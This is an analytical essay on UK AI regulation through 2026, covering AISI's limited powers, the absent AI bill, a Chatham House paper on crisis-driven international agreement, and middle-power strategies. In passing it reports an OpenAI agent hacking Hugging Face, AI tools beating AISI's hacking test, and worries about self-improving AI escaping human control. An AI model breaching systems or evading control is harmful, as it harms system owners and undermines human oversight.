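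In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That left discrimination, one of Jones's main concerns, to regulators.

AISI is still respected for its technical work. It recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. But AISI is not a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot fine them or stop a release.

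### The missing AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The party won but published no bill. Ministers delayed the plan in early 2025, partly to stay aligned with the new Trump administration, and later that year began discussing a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

As of December 2026, the Labour government, now led by Andy Burnham, still has no dedicated AI bill or timetable for one. According to Business Quarter, Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety by November 2027, although he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that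 the government has struggled to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

On 6 December, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds went further, rejecting a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release and saying that no single country could pass such a law. Constantin reports that he worried the UK could lose access to the best models. Officials also feared that AISI would lose its early access to American tools if the UK created a new regulator. In the same week, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal.

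Reynolds has a reasonable point about market size, since companies would lose far fewer customers by leaving the UK than by leaving the EU. His fear about AISI is plausible too, since a company may show more to a tester that cannot punish it. But the risk depends on what the law requires. The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, and most of the big American developers have signed the Code of Practice. If the UK required only the same tests and reports, these companies would spend little more to comply, so they would save little by leaving. A law that let the UK delay releases would be much riskier. South Korea has also passed a general AI law on its own, though it is much lighter than a law requiring testing before release.

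Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. Still, if Parliament passes the clause, the UK will have some statutory power over developers without an AI act, which is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning.

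### The arguments for and against waiting

Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, assessed the white paper against the government's ambitions to have the world's most trusted and pro-innovation system of AI governance and to lead the international conversation. They thought the sector-led approach could produce rules well suited to their context. But they feared that ministers would weaken existing protections in the name of innovation, and that decisions made elsewhere, especially in the EU, would leave the UK a "reluctant follower".

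The best argument for the British design is that regulators know their own industries. Katie O'Donovan, Google's UK policy director, told the 2023 event at Chatham House that British regulators were already acting on AI and pooling their expertise through a joint forum. Google has an interest in that arrangement, but the forum addresses the objection that regulators work alone. It can't give them new powers, though, or close the regulatory gap on general-purpose models. Existing law also needs updating on copyright, discrimination and AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

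Flexibility is a weaker argument against legislating than it first appears. The EU had to add rules for general-purpose models while it was still negotiating the Act, and then postponed the high-risk duties, so a government that waited avoided some mistakes. In 2023 Bengio criticised the Act for taking too many years and not yet suiting frontier systems, but he proposed a law of broad principles with a strong regulator that could adapt them quickly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends legislation, in the form of a narrow bill that leaves most of the detail to well-resourced authorities and stays consistent with US and EU rules. Both proposals would keep the flexibility while giving regulators legal power over developers.

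The investment argument is difficult to test because AI companies also come to the UK for its researchers and universities, so nobody can easily tell how many a narrow law on frontier models would have kept away. Going without legislation also weakens public trust. Innes told the 2023 event about a survey of some 4,000 people in Britain on what would help them trust AI. Their first choice was laws and regulations to make it safe, and their second was the chance to appeal to a person against an algorithm's decision.

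The UK has done better on Roberts and colleagues' second test than they feared, but mostly because of the Bletchley summit and AISI, which have little to do with the sector-led approach. Their warning about dependence looks sounder. When a frontier model causes trouble, the EU's AI Office has legal powers over its developer, while AISI needs the developer's cooperation. British users may benefit from changes made for the EU, but British ministers have no vote on what the EU requires.

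## The 2026 papers on why countries fail to coordinate and what the UK could do

Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on principles for AI before the UK passes more laws of its own. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible under present conditions, and that governments should prepare now to write them after a crisis. If they are right, Burnham could be waiting until a disaster for countries to agree. Their research paper came out in March 2026, eight months before he told MPs of his plan.

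### Why the main players do not agree

The rivalry between the US and China is the biggest obstacle to coordination. American companies lead in AI, so the US government could regulate them itself and has little reason to accept international limits. At present it prefers not to regulate them. The authors think China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Each government also fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage by building superintelligence first. Other countries feel the pressure too. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) had already described the US government and the big American technology companies as trying to make them choose between American and Chinese AI.

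International bodies are too weak to break the deadlock. The UN usually works by consensus, so its texts tend to contain only what the least willing members will accept. It can rarely override a government on technology. The US has also withdrawn from several international organisations and agreements.

Private companies hold most of the knowledge and computing power. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $527 billion in 2026. They compare this with €1 billion for enforcing and implementing the AI Act, and the £100 million over two years that the UK first gave the AI Security Institute (AISI). The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most of the $527 billion pays for data centres and chips, and a regulator can test a model without building one. Access matters more than spending, and regulators mostly see what developers choose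 to show them, although the EU's AI Office can now demand more.

The authors also think that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts. Public trust in scientists and officials has fallen, and companies run most of the tests on their own models. They cite the International AI Safety Report, which has contributors from more than 30 countries, as one example of experts cooperating across national divides.

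The paper describes both the EU and the UK as retreating, though they might still have pushed for agreement. According to the paper, the EU has moved from safety towards "competitiveness", under pressure from industry and for fear of an American backlash, and the Brussels effect has "yet to materialize in AI". Few countries have copied the AI Act, which supports the claim about the Brussels effect. The claim that the EU has retreated from safety is only partly true, because the Digital Omnibus left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. The paper also calls the Code of Practice non-binding and therefore vulnerable to political pressure, although the legal duties behind it are binding.

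Their description of the UK has remained more accurate. Labour has still not produced the AI rules it promised and has concentrated on American investment, including the Technology Prosperity Deal that the two governments signed in September 2025.

### The argument that agreement needs a crisis

The authors reason that if governments will not agree in normal times, agreement may have to wait until doing nothing is worse for them than coordinating. They borrow from political science the idea of a "focusing event", a rare, highly visible shock that holds public attention and briefly weakens the people who would normally block change. For AI, this could be a chain of system failures that freezes financial markets, or an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target and starts a conflict. Public attention soon moves on, so governments have little time to act.

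How well countries respond to a crisis depends on four conditions. People must see the event as a shared threat, someone must have authority to act that others accept, institutions must already exist to carry out the decisions, and the main players' interests must stay aligned long enough for the new rules to last. These conditions are drawn from three past crises, studied through published sources and interviews with crisis experts.

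Their example of successful coordination is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks and finance ministries rescued the banking system with emergency money and guarantees. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and a stronger Financial Stability Board replaced an older forum. The Basel III standards then changed how much capital banks must hold against losses. Regulators now score the biggest banks on their importance to the financial system, and banks that score high enough automatically face closer supervision and a higher capital requirement. The AI Act's computing threshold for powerful models works in much the same way.

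WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost the National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. The UK's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated much of the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally because, the authors argue, no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

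COVID-19 did far more harm than either, but it produced fewer lasting rules than the financial crisis did. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines. The authors criticise the later Pandemic Agreement because it has no binding terms on fair access to vaccines or on long-term funding.

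### What three cases can prove

The authors chose these cases for their different levels of impact and kinds of response. Including a failure was a good decision because it shows that the scale of a crisis alone does not produce rules. But because all three cases are crises, they cannot show that agreement needs one. Showing that would require looking at agreements that governments reached without a crisis.

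The paper itself mentions such an agreement, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. Governments adopted it quickly because American officials had drafted a text years before. The paper cites it to show the value of having a treaty ready, but because no sudden disaster preceded it, it is also evidence that patient diplomacy can produce binding rules.

The cases are also too few to show which conditions matter. The paper attributes the success of the financial response to four conditions: harm was symmetric, institutions existed, the causes were clear and authority was concentrated. Because all four were present in the one success, their effects can't be separated. Symmetric harm looks especially doubtful as an explanation, since Canada and Australia had no major bank failures and China's economy kept growing fast, yet all three adopted Basel III.

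The results are more modest than the phrase "binding international governance" suggests. Basel III is a set of standards that countries put into their own laws, not a treaty. The authors credit WannaCry with clarifying norms against state attacks on hospitals and other critical infrastructure, but they acknowledge in a footnote that UN experts had developed those norms as early as 2015.

Chernobyl would have been a better test, but the paper gives it only a few sentences. Within months of the 1986 reactor explosion, governments on both sides of the Cold War agreed to binding conventions through talks hosted by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed. The conventions required countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents and set out how they could help, but did not limit any country's reactors.

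The authors decline to define good governance, but they concede that past crises have not reliably produced it. Poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed the financial crisis, and the authors think this entrenched inequalities that persist today. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, another of their examples of rapid change, governments also expanded surveillance in ways that courts later found unlawful.

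The authors call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before a crisis. Their cases support the narrower claim that preparation helps when a crisis comes, but give much weaker support to the claim that little can happen until then.

### What governments could prepare

Most of the recommendations would be useful even if the theory behind them is wrong. Governments would draft treaties now and keep them ready. The drafts would fix the scope and main obligations and leave other parts as modules that could be adapted to the emergency. Governments would also agree on "red lines" for unacceptable risks, such as AI that helps design biological weapons. Crossing one would trigger agreed steps, such as reporting the threat.

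Under the authors' proposals, national AI safety institutes would have a formal role in emergencies, and experts from allied countries' institutes would form joint response teams. Governments would have emergency powers to demand data or temporarily restrict a system, under conditions set in advance and subject to the courts. Developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. Governments would also have direct lines to each other, like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

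Drafters of the ready-made treaty would have to settle its main obligations and the outline of enforcement, which the US and China cannot agree on. The paper argues that drafting commits nobody, so governments can put off the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until they adopt the text. That would save time on the wording but leave the most contentious questions for an emergency, when negotiators would have the least time to answer them.

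Giving safety institutes an emergency role is more achievable, because each government can do it without waiting for the others. The UK would probably need legislation to do this, and the inspection power in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 moved governments

After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July, attention in Europe turned to how the AI Office would use the AI Act. This fits the paper's point that governments mostly respond to crises through existing institutions. Britain's reaction to a cyberattack in late November is a fuller test of that point. The attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

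On 30 November Burnham announced an investigation, a review of every department's cyber defences and a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that two days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks.

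This looks like the pattern that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, but the attack explains only part of the government's response. The government had already introduced the cyber security bill, and Burnham's case for an international agreement was mainly about another danger, AI that improves itself without human direction. AISI had briefed him by letter on the growing risks, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before. The Straits Times reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Self-improving AI had not yet caused a disaster, so expert warnings seem to have moved the prime minister at least as much as the attack did.

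The attack also lacked most of the features the authors expect to lead to agreement. It hit one country, and investigators were still looking for the cause when Burnham spoke. The authors would therefore not have predicted a global deal, and none has followed. But their theory is hard to test, because whenever a crisis leads to no agreement, its defenders can say afterwards that one of the conditions was missing.

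### Other routes to influence

Before they turned to crises, Chatham House authors had looked for alternatives to copying EU law. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AI Act has no legal force outside the EU and is at odds with American and Chinese approaches. Thomas Schneider's essay, one of nine in the collection, is about the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU. The treaty sets binding principles, and each country can write a "differentiated" law to apply them. The UK, the US and the EU all signed it in September 2024, which is another counterexample to the idea that agreement needs a crisis. But it exempts national security and gives governments wide discretion over how to apply it to companies, so it puts little pressure on frontier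 developers. In another essay, Elliot Jones considers an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. The laboratory could give public researchers computing power that no single country could afford and draw talent away from private labs. By March 2026 Krasodomski, who edited the essays, and his co-authors thought that expanding the existing network of safety institutes was a better starting point than a new international organisation.

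A country can also try to depend less on the US and China. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) offer four strategies for middle powers, countries such as the UK, France and Canada that have substantial AI capacity but are far behind the two leaders. A country can specialise, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It can align with one of the leaders, as the United Arab Emirates did by joining the American Stargate data-centre project. It can share resources and rules with other countries, as EU members do. Or it can hedge by combining suppliers, as Japan does by using American cloud services alongside its own language models. An aligned country may have to accept its partner's standards, while hedging takes a lot of technical expertise. The UK's deal with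 Washington looks like alignment, which would help explain why ministers hesitate over rules that Washington might dislike. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes a similar view of the limits, arguing that middle powers cannot match the leaders and should not cut themselves off from them, but need enough capacity to keep a choice.

### Middle powers or the G20

Two comments from late 2026 suggest different partners for the UK. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help. In December, Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the UK could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but would need the support of the US and China.

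Cooperation among middle powers is easier to start. On 13 October the UK and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated testing of models and work on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) had also argued in June, drawing on earlier cyber crises, that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Joint testing could give them better evidence and a common position, but it would not oblige any company to change a model, and most leading developers are American or Chinese.

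The G20 includes both governments that could impose such changes, so it offers more but is also more likely to fail. Krasodomski also co-wrote the March paper, which argued that better-designed summits would not resolve the conflict among the main players and counted the G20 among the bodies that had made no substantial progress on AI. His two positions are compatible if the events of November created an opening. The G20 also meets one of the paper's conditions, since it is an existing institution that governments have used in a crisis before.

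Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, expects less from European initiative. In *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), an interview in Chatham House's magazine, he calls for urgent regulation but thinks Europe will have to follow the US. This is hard to dispute for the technology itself but less convincing for law, because the AI Act already imposes duties on American developers that Congress has not. The White House also opposes most AI rules, so a Europe that followed its lead today would regulate less, when Mallaby wants it to regulate more.

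Getting China to cooperate will depend partly on how Western governments describe the danger. In September, Krasodomski (2026) wrote in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously, but not used as an excuse to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with China. Chinese officials would have little reason to sign an agreement that seemed designed to keep their companies behind.

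Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" has four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. If the March paper is right about China, independent checks will be the hardest to agree, and the UK does not legally require them at home either. Incident reporting has better prospects because rival governments accepted something like it after Chernobyl, and it would not require anyone to hand over a model or stop building one.
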